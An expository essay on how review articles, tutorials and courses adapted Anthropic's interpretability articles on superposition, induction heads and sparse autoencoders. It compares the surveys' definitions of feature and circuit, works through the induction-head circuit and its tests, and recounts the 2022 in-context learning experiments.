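# How surveys, tutorials and university courses made superposition, induction heads and sparse dictionary learning standard teaching material

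## What are the three ideas, and where were they first published?

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations, though researchers disagree about the field's boundaries. Three of its ideas have become standard teaching material: superposition, a hypothesis about how networks store information; induction heads, a component that researchers found inside language models; and sparse dictionary learning, a method for separating stored information into its parts. Most readers met all three through long articles that the AI company Anthropic published on its website between 2021 and 2023. Review articles, tutorials and university courses then turned them into definitions, exercises and assigned readings. These retellings are nearly always shorter than the originals, so they may leave out some of the many qualifications that the original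 authors attached to their claims.

### The vocabulary

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split can look arbitrary. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Ralph", which is typically one token after a space and otherwise two, "R" and "alph". The model turns each token into a list of numbers, transforms these lists through a series of layers, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it computes along the way, called activations, change with every input. The weights are set during training and stay fixed afterwards. A neuron is a single unit in a layer, and its activation is one number.

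The language models discussed here are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Elhage and colleagues describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and is the only way layers pass information to one another. Attention layers alternate with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention layers contain attention heads, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. MLP layers contain the neurons and work on each position separately.

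The stream has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons communicating through it. A small model's stream may have hundreds of dimensions (numbers per position), and a large model's may have tens of thousands. But a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a fifty-layer model, the earlier layers already contain a hundred neurons for each stream dimension.

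The terms "feature" and "circuit" come from an earlier project on image recognition. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, who described the work in *Zoom In* (2020), spent thousands of hours looking at individual neurons, many of them in a vision network called InceptionV1. The paper's glossary defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number that depends on what the network receives. They were interested in features that were recognisable properties, such as a curve at a certain angle or a floppy ear. They claimed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations, where a direction is a mix of neurons in fixed proportions. Later authors call this kind of claim the linear representation hypothesis.

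A circuit, in their usage, is a set of features and the weights that connect them. For instance, one neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and its incoming weights make it respond more strongly to windows at the top of the patch of image it covers and wheels at the bottom. Researchers who moved on to language models also counted attention heads as parts of a circuit.

### The ideas in brief

**Superposition** is a hypothesised way for a layer to store more features than it has dimensions, by giving them overlapping directions. Olah and colleagues found that after the layer with a clean car detector, InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell which of the two is present, as long as cars and dogs do not appear in the same place.

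Superposition is a proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons, which are neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers can observe this behavior directly, but whether superposition causes it is a separate question. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated that question in *Toy Models of Superposition* by building very small networks whose features they had chosen themselves.

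An **induction head** is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that such heads might account for most in-context learning in large models. The paper defines in-context learning as a model predicting later tokens in a text better than earlier ones, without any change to its weights. Other researchers use the term for a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt.

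**Sparse dictionary learning** describes each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on another network's activations. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components*, a summary for general readers, describes a neuron that is active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers hope an SAE will have a separate hidden unit, or latent, for each of these. Even if it does, those latents may not match anything the model itself uses.

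Sparse dictionary learning builds on the idea of superposition. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham and colleagues reasoned that superposition helps a network only if each feature is active on few inputs, since overlapping features that were often active together would interfere with one another. If so, it may be possible to recover the network's features by looking for a set of directions in which any given activation can be rebuilt from just a few. A month later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reported training a sparse autoencoder on a one-layer transformer. According to Anthropic's summary of the paper (2023), this split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. Induction heads do not depend on either of the other ideas.

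### The publication record

| Date | Work | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 March 2020 | Olah and colleagues, *Zoom In* | Distill |
| 22 December 2021 | Elhage and colleagues, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* | Anthropic's website |
| 8 March 2022 | Olsson and colleagues, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* | Anthropic's website; arXiv in September 2022 |
| 14 September 2022 | Elhage and colleagues, *Toy Models of Superposition* | Anthropic's website; also arXiv |
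| September 2023 | Cunningham and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* | arXiv, then a peer-reviewed conference |
| 4 October 2023 | Bricken and colleagues, *Towards Monosemanticity* | Anthropic's website |

Distill was an online journal for interactive articles about machine learning. ArXiv is a public server where researchers post papers without peer review, and a copy there makes an article easier to find and cite. The four articles on Anthropic's website are lab web articles, meaning that an AI laboratory published them on its own site without journal or conference review.

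Chris Olah wrote most of the text of the Distill article, *Zoom In*, while he worked at OpenAI, and he then led the transformer project at Anthropic. The index page of Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which includes all four web articles, briefly explains why the team published its own work. The team thought that interpretability research benefits from interactive articles and would previously have submitted to Distill, but Distill had gone on hiatus. So they built a website, and cited the researcher David Ha as a precedent.

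The work people usually cite for an idea is not always where it first appeared. Olah and colleagues used the word "superposition" in 2020, two and a half years before *Toy Models*, and Elhage, Hume and colleagues say the idea was not new. Induction heads got their name in the December 2021 article, but the article with that name in its title came out in March 2022. Cunningham and colleagues call dictionary learning a well-known problem and cite a 1997 paper.

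How much the missing peer review matters is debatable. Some specialists seem to want readers to know about it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), opens with a diagram that shows formally published work in orange and work without peer review in green. But the lab web articles did receive some scrutiny. Elhage and colleagues thank many people who commented on their draft, and the site has room for comments and replications from other researchers, as Distill's did.

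The format also lets authors revise. In *Thread*, the introduction to the Distill series, Cammarata, Carter and colleagues (2020) called it a living document and invited corrections. Elhage and colleagues likewise corrected their paper after they found a bug in their software. In the original text, the induction heads of their two-layer example model depend on a single head in the layer below, which attends mainly to the previous token. The corrected diagram shows that two of those induction heads also depend on another head, which attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism still held, but that particular model was more complicated than first described. The old diagram remains, under a notice that directs the reader to the correction further down the page. Someone who copied the diagram into lecture slides in early 2022 would have had to return to the page to learn of the correction.

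### What the articles left for others to do

The papers are long. Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has no layers and work up to two, using tensor products that many readers will not have met, and they add appendices. Olsson and colleagues make six separate arguments from 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations, which remove or replace a component's output to see what changes. No lecturer can cover all this in an hour, and few students will read it without help.

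The interactive parts are hard to reproduce in other media. Elhage and colleagues show the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book and ask readers to isolate one head at a time and move the cursor over the tokens to see where it attends. Doing this is much of what persuades readers, but a printed review can show one frame at most, and a course that wants to give students the same experience has to rebuild it in code. Anthropic did some of this work itself, publishing a set of exercises alongside the 2021 article and a series of videos that it described as very rough informal talks.

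The definitions were also loose. Olsson and colleagues conceded that the earlier article had been "a bit vague" about what an induction head is, and that the team had used the name for a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They replaced this with a test of behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Nobody produced even a test of this kind for "feature". Elhage, Hume and colleagues considered three working definitions and said they had written with one of them in mind, roughly that a feature is a property that would have its own neuron in a sufficiently large network. They added that it was probably important not to commit to a definition too early. That is reasonable during a research programme, but it makes it harder to write a glossary or set an exam.

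Finally, the team wrote for people who were already following its work. The 2021 article repeatedly refers to "our next paper", and the next paper opens by summarising the last one. In his video *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, hoped that newcomers could follow but expected viewers to get more out of it if they had read *A Mathematical Framework*. The team assumed even more background in its smaller updates, and in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) it asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) continued the habit in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, which presents new work on superposition as an informal note building on an idea from earlier papers and updates.

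Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety A Review*, complained that the most accessible introductions were "scattered in a blog or list format". They offered their review as a way to reduce "research debt", the backlog of results that nobody has yet digested and explained properly. They took the term from a 2017 essay that Olah co-wrote.

### How to tell whether a caveat survived

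A caveat is a qualification that the original authors attached to a claim, such as the models they tested it on or the strength of their evidence. Retellings have to leave things out, so a missing caveat does not prove carelessness, and dropping one can be right if later experiments have settled the question. A reader can check whether the caveat appears next to the claim (in the same passage, box or exercise), elsewhere in the same text, or not at all. Someone who only looks up a definition will not see a caveat in a limitations section forty pages later. A bare citation of the original counts as leaving the caveat out, because the student would have to open the original to find it.

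A claim can have several caveats, and each needs to be checked separately. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence from ablations for small models without MLP layers. For large models, they described their evidence as preliminary, indirect and mainly correlational. The one-line summary on the index page of Anthropic's series presents their main claim, that in-context learning works mostly through induction heads, as a hypothesis, but omits this difference between small and large models. For *Toy Models*, the same page describes small models in which the origins of polysemantic neurons "can be fully understood". It omits the caveat by Elhage, Hume and colleagues in the article that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

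## How did review articles turn lab articles into standard definitions?

Survey writers have to organize the material and define their terms before they report any findings. Those choices largely determine what newcomers think a feature or a circuit is, especially if they never read the original articles. Since 2022, survey writers in mechanistic interpretability have made different choices from one another, partly because they were writing for different readers.

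### Readers and schemes

In *Toward Transparent AI*, Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 300 works for an audience of engineers. They called the status quo in interpretability research "largely unproductive" and asked for tools that help people find and fix faults in networks. They sorted methods first by the part of the network that each method explains (weights, single neurons, subnetworks, or the representation in a whole layer) and then by whether it works during or after training. They chose this order because how a technique operates on a network usually matters more to an engineer with a goal than when it is used.

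This scheme spreads the subject matter of the lab articles across several chapters. Circuits are one of three approaches to subnetworks, alongside sparse weights and modular design. Polysemantic neurons appear in the chapter on single neurons, where Räuker and colleagues call them a "hazard" because interpretations of them are more likely to be wrong or incomplete and because attackers can exploit them. They write that how and why these neurons form "remains an open question", and give only two sentences to a suggestion that such neurons represent information more efficiently. The survey first appeared in July 2022, two months before *Toy Models of Superposition*, when superposition was not yet the usual explanation.

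Bereska and Gavves wrote for AI researchers and practitioners and were motivated by safety. They present their key ideas mainly in numbered boxes. The chapter on core concepts has four boxes headed "Definition", which give two alternative definitions of feature and one each of circuit and motif, a pattern that recurs across models and tasks. Six more boxes are headed "Hypothesis". Superposition is Hypothesis 1 and the linear representation hypothesis is Hypothesis 2. Two others concern universality, the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits, and the last two concern language models as simulators of the people and processes behind their training text.

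A box is easy to cite or copy onto a slide. Doing so keeps the word "Hypothesis" but leaves out most of the qualifications, because they are in the running text. For instance, two other explanations of polysemantic neurons appear above the superposition box.

Bereska and Gavves also turn a hypothesis into a definition within a couple of pages of their review. Hypothesis 2 begins "Features are directions in activation space". They then report a counterexample to its strict form by Engels and colleagues, who found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which no single direction can capture. Yet the next part of the review opens with "Having defined features as directions in activation space".

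*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) is written for more mathematical readers and uses one notation throughout. It divides techniques into those that locate the inputs or components responsible for a prediction and those that decode the information stored in activations. It then catalogues mechanisms that researchers have found in language models and gives an overview of software tools.

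A small example shows what the notation does to a lab article. Take a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLP layers. Ignore where each head attends and keep only what it does to the information it reads. Write x for a token's starting vector, W1 and W2 for the two heads' matrices, and U for the final matrix that turns a vector into a score for every possible next token. Each head adds its output to the stream, so multiplying out gives

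scores = xU + xW1U + xW2U + xW1W2U.

The first term goes straight from input to output. Each of the middle two passes through one head. The last passes through both, because the second head's input includes the first head's output. Elhage and colleagues built up to this kind of decomposition gradually, while the primer covers it in half a page. Ferrando and colleagues credit the underlying rearrangement of attention to Kobayashi and colleagues as well, so students see the lab article as one source among several.

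Using a single notation also requires deciding what each term means. Ferrando and colleagues use "neuron" only for a value that has just passed through an element-wise non-linear function, which in a transformer happens in the MLP layers. Elsewhere they use "unit" or "dimension". But Bereska and Gavves, in their box on superposition, compare the number of features with the number of neurons. A student who combined the two texts would conclude that the residual stream cannot have superposition, since it has no neurons by Ferrando and colleagues' definition. Barez and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the number of features with the number of dimensions.

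Rai, Zhou and colleagues wrote *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) for the least experienced readers, such as new doctoral students. They complain that the two other surveys of that year are organized by technique, which helps only readers who already know what the techniques are for. They organize theirs around research questions instead. They take their three fundamental objects of study, features, circuits and universality, from *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues had offered them as speculative claims about neural networks. In the review, the three become the headings of a "Beginner's Roadmap", with a workflow under each.

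The roadmap divides the study of features into targeted and open-ended studies. In a targeted study, the researcher looks for a property chosen in advance, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. In an open-ended study, the researcher wants to find out what features are there, and the worked example uses sparse autoencoders. The roadmap thus presents sparse dictionary learning as a tool for open-ended study, and it uses the induction circuit to illustrate what a circuit is. Superposition has no heading of its own in the table of contents, perhaps because it is neither an object a student could look for nor a technique to apply.

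*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) is a review organised around what the field has not solved. More than two dozen people co-wrote it, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, MIT, Harvard and elsewhere. Later writers cite it as an authority on the field's limits. Barez and colleagues, for example, cite it for the view that only some concepts are represented linearly, and for the gap between explaining a mechanism and controlling it.

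The author list also shows how small this group of researchers is. It includes Nanda, who co-wrote two of the original lab articles; Casper, who co-wrote the 2022 survey for engineers; and Biderman and Geva, who are senior advisors on the survey by Barez and colleagues. Yao co-wrote both that survey and the one by Rai and colleagues. When two surveys agree on a definition, the agreement may come from the same few people, so it is weaker evidence than it seems.

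In their survey, Barez and colleagues (2026) begin by asking whether understanding how models work makes them safer, a question they think earlier writers mostly treated as settled. They complain that researchers use basic words such as "concept" and "feature" inconsistently and therefore mistake one result for another. For example, showing that an intervention changes a behaviour establishes much less than identifying the mechanism behind it. For each method, they discuss what it assumes about a model's internals and how strong a claim it can support. They also released code notebooks with worked examples that reproduce key findings, so readers can rerun them.

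### What counts as a feature

The reviews define "feature" differently. Rai and colleagues define it as a human-interpretable property of the input that a language model encodes in its activations. For the token "dog", a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Bereska and Gavves define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, much as cells are the units of organisms, which cannot be broken down into simpler independent factors. They rejected a definition based on human understanding because a network's features may become more alien as its abilities grow.

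Bereska and Gavves's second box offers an alternative definition of features as whatever a network would ideally give its own neuron if it had enough neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues had used this definition in 2022, but Bereska and Gavves credit it to Bricken and colleagues, who wrote a year later. A student who follows the citation will find the article about sparse autoencoders and may not learn that the definition came from work on toy models.

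In a footnote, Ferrando and colleagues define features as the fundamental unit of information in activations and as representations of human-interpretable input properties. This definition combines the two rival ideas but doesn't cover cases where they conflict.

The two definitions conflict. Changes to an image that are too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify it, and Bereska and Gavves cite research that interprets such changes as features the network uses but people can't understand. These could be features under Bereska and Gavves' definition but not under the one by Rai and colleagues, however much the network relies on them. Conversely, people understand "red square", and a model may well encode it, but if the model builds it out of "red" and "square", it isn't a unit in Bereska and Gavves' sense.

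Barez and colleagues added a causal requirement that the others leave out. They define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that is recognisable in different contexts, and a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the concept and is causally relevant to it. Suppose a researcher trains a probe that can read a sentence's length from a model's activations. Sentence length is now a feature by Rai and colleagues' definition, but not yet by Barez and colleagues', because the model might never use the information. The researcher would still have to change that part of the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

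"Geometric structure" is deliberately vague. It covers both a direction and the circle of weekdays. The circle fits badly with the alternative definition in Bereska and Gavves, because a position on a circle takes two numbers and a neuron supplies only one. Barez and colleagues are less consistent about human understanding. In their box for "concept", they write that a concept need not have a natural human description, but in the text introducing their box for "feature", they refer to representations of human-interpretable concepts.

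Two texts from July 2026 leave the definition of a feature unsettled. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) defines an activation feature as a scalar coordinate or learned variable extracted from an activation. In the linear case, this is the inner product of the activation with a chosen direction. The definition is precise but very permissive, since any direction yields such a number. To compensate, Zhao treats features as hypotheses about which variables a model uses and relies on experiments to sort them. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a survey that moves from circuits to symbolic reasoning, gives no formal definition when it introduces sparse autoencoders. It describes what the method finds as relatively pure "units of meaning" that humans can interpret.

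| Source | A feature is | Must people understand it? | Must the model use it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bereska and Gavves, first definition | A unit with no simpler independent factors | No | Not part of the definition |
| Bereska and Gavves, alternative | What a network with enough neurons would give its own neuron | No | Not part of the definition |
| Ferrando and colleagues | The fundamental unit of information in activations, representing an input property | Yes | Not part of the definition |
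| Rai and colleagues | An input property encoded in activations | Yes | Not part of the definition |
| Barez and colleagues | A geometric structure tied to a concept | No in the boxes, yes in the text between them | Yes |
| Zhao | A scalar coordinate or learned variable taken from an activation | No | Left to later experiments |

Each definition requires different work from a student. Under the definition by Rai and colleagues, the student is finished once people can agree on a label, and has no way to notice that the labels cover only part of what the network does. Under Bereska and Gavves' first definition, the student has to show that a candidate does not break down any further, a negative claim that a better method could later overturn. Their alternative definition refers to a network that nobody has trained, but it gives a reason for using a sparse autoencoder, whose large hidden layer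 can stand in for the missing neurons. The definition by Barez and colleagues requires an experiment every time, so fewer features qualify and each takes more work to identify. It seems the best of these for research meant to support safety claims, because a monitor built on information that the model doesn't use could fail without warning.

### What counts as a circuit

The definition of a circuit is more widely agreed on. Nearly everyone now describes a circuit as a subgraph, meaning some of the nodes and connections in a diagram of the network's computation, though they disagree about what the nodes are.

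Bereska and Gavves kept the original definition of a circuit as features and the weights connecting them. That definition fits the car detector in InceptionV1 but fits language models less well, because the nodes in the induction circuit that Rai and colleagues draw are two attention heads, which are not features under any definition. Researchers could treat the heads as connections and look for the features they connect, but they have usually not done so. Rai and colleagues explain that after *Zoom In*, researchers extended the word "circuit" to connections between the outputs of whole components, and some extended it further, to any general flow of information through a model. They accept all of these as the study of circuits so long as the goal is to find computational pathways.

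Barez and colleagues allow both kinds of node. They use "mechanism" for what happens in the network and "circuit" for one way of describing it. They also distinguish two research programmes that use the word "circuit". In one, researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a behaviour across a dataset of prompts. In the other, they trace how features interact to produce the output for a single prompt. A student who reads that somebody "found the circuit" for a task needs to know which kind they mean, because a circuit traced for one prompt may not hold for another.

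The 2021 lab article uses "circuit" in a third sense, for parts of a single attention head. The query-key (QK) circuit is the product of matrices that determines where the head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit is the product that determines what it copies. Ferrando and colleagues use the terms this way. Neither circuit carries out a task by itself, but Barez and colleagues list QK circuits directly below the induction circuit as examples of their general definition.

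Zhao gives the strictest definition of a circuit, as a small subgraph whose variables must be enough to reproduce a chosen behaviour when a researcher intervenes on the network in stated ways. He insists that specifying the interventions is part of the definition. The standard test is activation patching, which works as follows for an induction circuit.

1. Give the model a clean prompt with the pattern A B … A, after which it should predict B.
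2. Give it a corrupted prompt in which the earlier A B is different, so that there is nothing to copy.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one internal activation with its value from the clean run.
4. Measure how much of the original behaviour comes back.

The last step is to pick a number that isolates the behaviour, such as the model's output for B minus its output for a wrong token. The score is then (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted). If the difference is 4 on the clean prompt, 0 on the corrupted one and 3 after the patch, the score is 0.75, which means that patching the activation restores three quarters of the difference lost in the corrupted run.

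Scores below 0 or above 1 can also occur, and Zhao interprets them as signs of non-linear interactions between the patched activation and the rest of the network. He cautions that an activation with a high score may not be the only cause, and that one with a low score may still matter because a second circuit may be doing the same job. He therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, controls that patch unrelated activations, and tests on prompts that weren't used to find the circuit.

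The weaker definitions require none of this. Barez and colleagues ask only that the parts "jointly contribute" to a behaviour, though they discuss causal verification at length elsewhere. A student could meet that definition with a much larger and vaguer diagram than Zhao would accept.

### Universality as question, hypothesis or premise

Of the three ideas that Rai and colleagues took from *Zoom In*, universality has had the most mixed success. They define it as the extent to which similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks, so it has to be measured and may turn out to be low. They explain that the extent matters because many studies of features and circuits used toy models or small language models. If the findings are universal, they carry over to large models that nobody has examined. If not, researchers will have to do a great deal of separate work on every model.

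Bereska and Gavves split the idea that different networks learn similar features and circuits into two hypotheses. In the weak version, networks converge on similar solutions that follow common principles, but the particular features and circuits can vary with details such as the random starting weights. In the strong version, the same core features and circuits appear in every network trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques. They cite a study of how networks learn group composition, the operation that combines two elements of an algebraic group, which found evidence for the weak version but not the strong one. This matters for teaching because, if only the weak version holds, a student who has learned one model's circuit should expect another model to solve the same problem, but not necessarily with the same parts.

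Sawant and Krejčí call universality "a fundamental premise" of the field and add that, if it were false, efforts to understand large language models would be "practically doomed to failure". This is much stronger than anything in the two earlier surveys, and the argument does not support it, because the field's dependence on universality is no reason to believe in it. Sawant and Krejčí also overstate the danger if Rai and colleagues are right that, without universality, each model would take more work to study. And if only the weak version of universality holds, Sawant and Krejčí's premise that similar networks trained on similar data "will naturally form similar internal computational circuits" may well be too strong.

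### Marking what is established

The boxes in Bereska and Gavves separate definitions from hypotheses, and a few cite a source, but none shows how strong the evidence is. Later writers tried to show this.

Barez and colleagues colour every citation orange or green, as in their opening diagram. Orange covers books and peer-reviewed papers, and green covers preprints, technical reports, workshop papers and blog posts. They ask readers to treat green sources with caution and check whether they have since been published, but not to assume they are low quality, since some come from leading organisations and may have had substantial internal review. By these rules, most of the founding articles on Anthropic's website are green.

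The colours show students whether a source was peer reviewed, which an ordinary reference list can hide, but they apply to whole documents rather than individual claims. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* rest on much the same idea but get different colours because only the first was peer reviewed. A well-supported causal result and a speculative aside in the same lab article are both green.

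Zhao labels individual claims by how rigorous they are. A plain "theorem" or "proposition" has exact conditions and a proof, either in the book or in the literature it cites. "Informal" means a summary that leaves the exact formulation to the source, and "schematic" formulas only illustrate a mechanism. The main statement about superposition is labelled "informal" and says that a layer can hold more features than it has dimensions if few of them are active at once and their directions are nearly at right angles. A diagram shows when networks should use superposition, and Zhao adds that it is a conceptual map, not a theorem about every layer of every model. This labelling is closer to what a student needs, although readers need some mathematics to benefit from it.

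Barez and colleagues also use boxes, of five kinds, including a red "warning" box for limitations and common misconceptions. This box can make a caveat as prominent as a definition, which Bereska and Gavves' layout did not do. However, the statement that superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models is in ordinary text rather than a warning box, several paragraphs below the blue box that defines superposition.

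They separate foundational concepts from hypotheses. In one chapter they cover concepts such as features, polysemantic neurons and circuits, and promise to avoid committing to specific hypotheses. In the next they cover "core hypotheses", which they say nobody has rigorously proven: linear representation, superposition, universality, and the idea that a model has special access to its own workings. A student could in principle accept the whole first chapter while rejecting the second. But in the first chapter they already explain polysemantic neurons as a result of "representational constraints and superposition", even though superposition is one of the hypotheses that chapter was meant to leave open. In the second they then warn that polysemantic neurons do not by themselves show that superposition is the cause.

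Sawant and Krejčí, by contrast, followed a published protocol for scoping reviews, which map a literature without having to judge the quality of each study. They searched a preprint server and Google Scholar, and accepted preprints and technical reports alongside peer-reviewed papers. The protocol is respectable, and they openly state in the methods chapter that they did no formal appraisal. But two chapters later they write, without any qualification, that polysemantic neurons are "a direct consequence of superposition".

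## What was claimed for induction heads, and what do surveys say now?

People use "induction head" for at least three things: an attention head that passes a certain test on repeated text, a head that works with an earlier head in a particular way, and the component responsible for in-context learning. A head may pass the test through some other mechanism, and a head that meets the first two definitions may still explain little in-context learning. The evidence for the three is very uneven, so a survey that switches between these meanings can make a weak claim look as well supported as a strong one.

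### The circuit

If the text "Mr Dursley ... Mr D" is split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs", "ley", ..., "Mr", "D", the next token should be "urs". In a transformer with two attention layers, two heads can work together to predict it.

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head at "urs" attends to the token just before it and writes information into the stream that amounts to "preceded by D". It does the same everywhere, so "ley" gets "preceded by urs".
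2. In the second layer, the induction head at the final "D" computes a query from the current token and compares it with a key from each earlier position. The key at "urs" contains "preceded by D", so it matches, and most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The head copies the token it attends to into the stream at the final "D", which raises the score of "urs" as the next token.

If "urs" does come next, the same steps predict "ley", so the circuit can repeat a whole passage. It works for any tokens because it doesn't rely on a stored table of which tokens usually follow which.

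Matching and copying use different weights. Write x_i for the vector in the stream at position i. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, the head's attention score from position i to an earlier position j is

score(i, j) = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions the head works in. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights a(i, j) that add up to 1, and the head then outputs the sum over j of a(i, j) x_j W_OV. These are the query-key and output-value circuits in matrix form: W_QK does the matching and W_OV the copying. To see how sharp the attention can be, drop the gap in the example so that there are six tokens, and suppose that "urs" scores 5 and the other five positions score 0. Then "urs" gets e⁵ / (e⁵ + 5), or about 97% of the attention.

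A single layer can't do this. The score depends only on what the stream contains at the two positions, and at the start the stream at "urs" holds nothing about the "D" before it. The previous-token head supplies that. Write e_j for the starting vector at position j and P for the previous-token head's output-value matrix. If that head attends only to the previous token, the stream at j becomes e_j + e_(j−1)P. Leave the query as e_i and ignore the division by √d, and the induction head's score is

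e_i W_QK e_jᵀ + e_i W_QK Pᵀ e_(j−1)ᵀ.

The left-hand term compares the current token with the token at j, and the right-hand term compares it with the token before j. In an induction head, the right-hand term must be large when the current token matches the token before j. This arrangement, in which an earlier head's output feeds into a later head's keys, is called K-composition. Olsson and colleagues point out that the attended token's identity hardly affects where the head attends, although it is what the head copies.

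Some models seem to produce the same behaviour differently. In GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism. The earlier head attends from the final "D" to the previous "D" and copies its position. The induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters through the induction head's query. The mechanism requires a model that stores positions in the residual stream, and the models that Olsson and colleagues trained do not. A student who has learned only the K-composition circuit could therefore examine an induction head in GPT-2 and wrongly conclude that it is not one.

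### The test

The behavioural definition of 2022 avoids this problem. Olsson and colleagues chose it because analysing weights is much harder in large models with MLP layers. By this definition, an induction head on a repeated sequence of random tokens attends to the token that would come next if the sequence repeated (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). The tokens have to be random because a simpler head could do well on ordinary text by attending to any earlier token that would plausibly come next.

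The usual score for induction heads measures only attention. The test uses a random sequence of length T, repeated once. Each token in the second copy also appears T positions earlier, and the token that followed that earlier occurrence is T − 1 positions back. The score is the average attention that the head gives to that position, over all tokens in the second copy.

With T = 4, the sequence is w x y z w x y z. The head should attend three positions back, from position 5 (w) to position 2 (x), from 6 to 3, from 7 to 4, and from 8 to 5. The last case stays inside the second copy because the token that followed the first z is the second w. If the four attention weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6, the score is their average, 0.8. A previous-token head, which always attends one position back, would score close to 0.

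Researchers use different repeated sequences and average over different numbers of them. Olsson and colleagues repeated 25 random tokens four times and averaged over ten examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) repeated 50 tokens once and averaged over 1,000 sequences.

The attention score is easy to code, but it tests only half the definition. Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads with good prefix matching but negative copying scores. These heads attend to the right token and then make it less likely. They aren't induction heads by the 2022 definition, but anyone who used only the attention score would count them.

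The wording of the definition has also caused trouble. In the version Olsson and colleagues posted in September 2022, a head with prefix matching attends to earlier tokens "that were followed by the current and/or recent tokens". In the Dursley example, the token followed by "D" is "Mr", but the head should attend to "urs". The next sentence of the definition describes this correctly. According to the article's change log, they had replaced "preceded by" with "followed by". The earlier wording fits the circuit better, so the correction seems to have introduced the mistake.

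A similar phrase appears in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey of explanation methods. The phrase correctly describes the earlier of the two heads, but the survey then attributes prefix matching to that head, when the later head does it. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) defines an induction head more clearly, as one that attends to the token B next to the previous occurrence of the current token A.

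### The experiments of 2022

The claim that made induction heads famous was about in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured this using a model's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct token. They subtracted the loss at the 50th token of a text from the loss at the 500th, averaged the difference over many texts, and called the result the in-context learning score. If the average loss is 3.0 at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, the score is −0.4, which means the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

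Their 34 models included small ones with one to six layers, some with MLP layers and some without. They also studied six larger models that Anthropic used for other projects, from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and a few small models with modified attention. They saved 200 snapshots of each small model during training but only 14 or 15 of each large one. They had one training run per model.

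The first argument was about timing. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training. The gap between the loss on early and late tokens in the context grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, which for the large models came perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. The change was visible as a bump in the overall training loss. One-layer models had no bump, no induction heads and hardly any in-context learning by this measure.

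Olsson and colleagues called this window a phase change and used the opening of the first Harry Potter book to examine what the model had learned during it. After the phase change, the model was better at predicting the end of "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text. An induction head would cause both the improvement and the error.

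Timing alone doesn't show causation, so they also changed the architecture to let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before it, in a proportion learned during training. With this change, a single layer can form induction heads, which otherwise need a previous-token head in an earlier layer. If induction heads drive the phase change, modified one-layer models should go through it, and they did. Modified two-layer models went through it earlier than ordinary ones.

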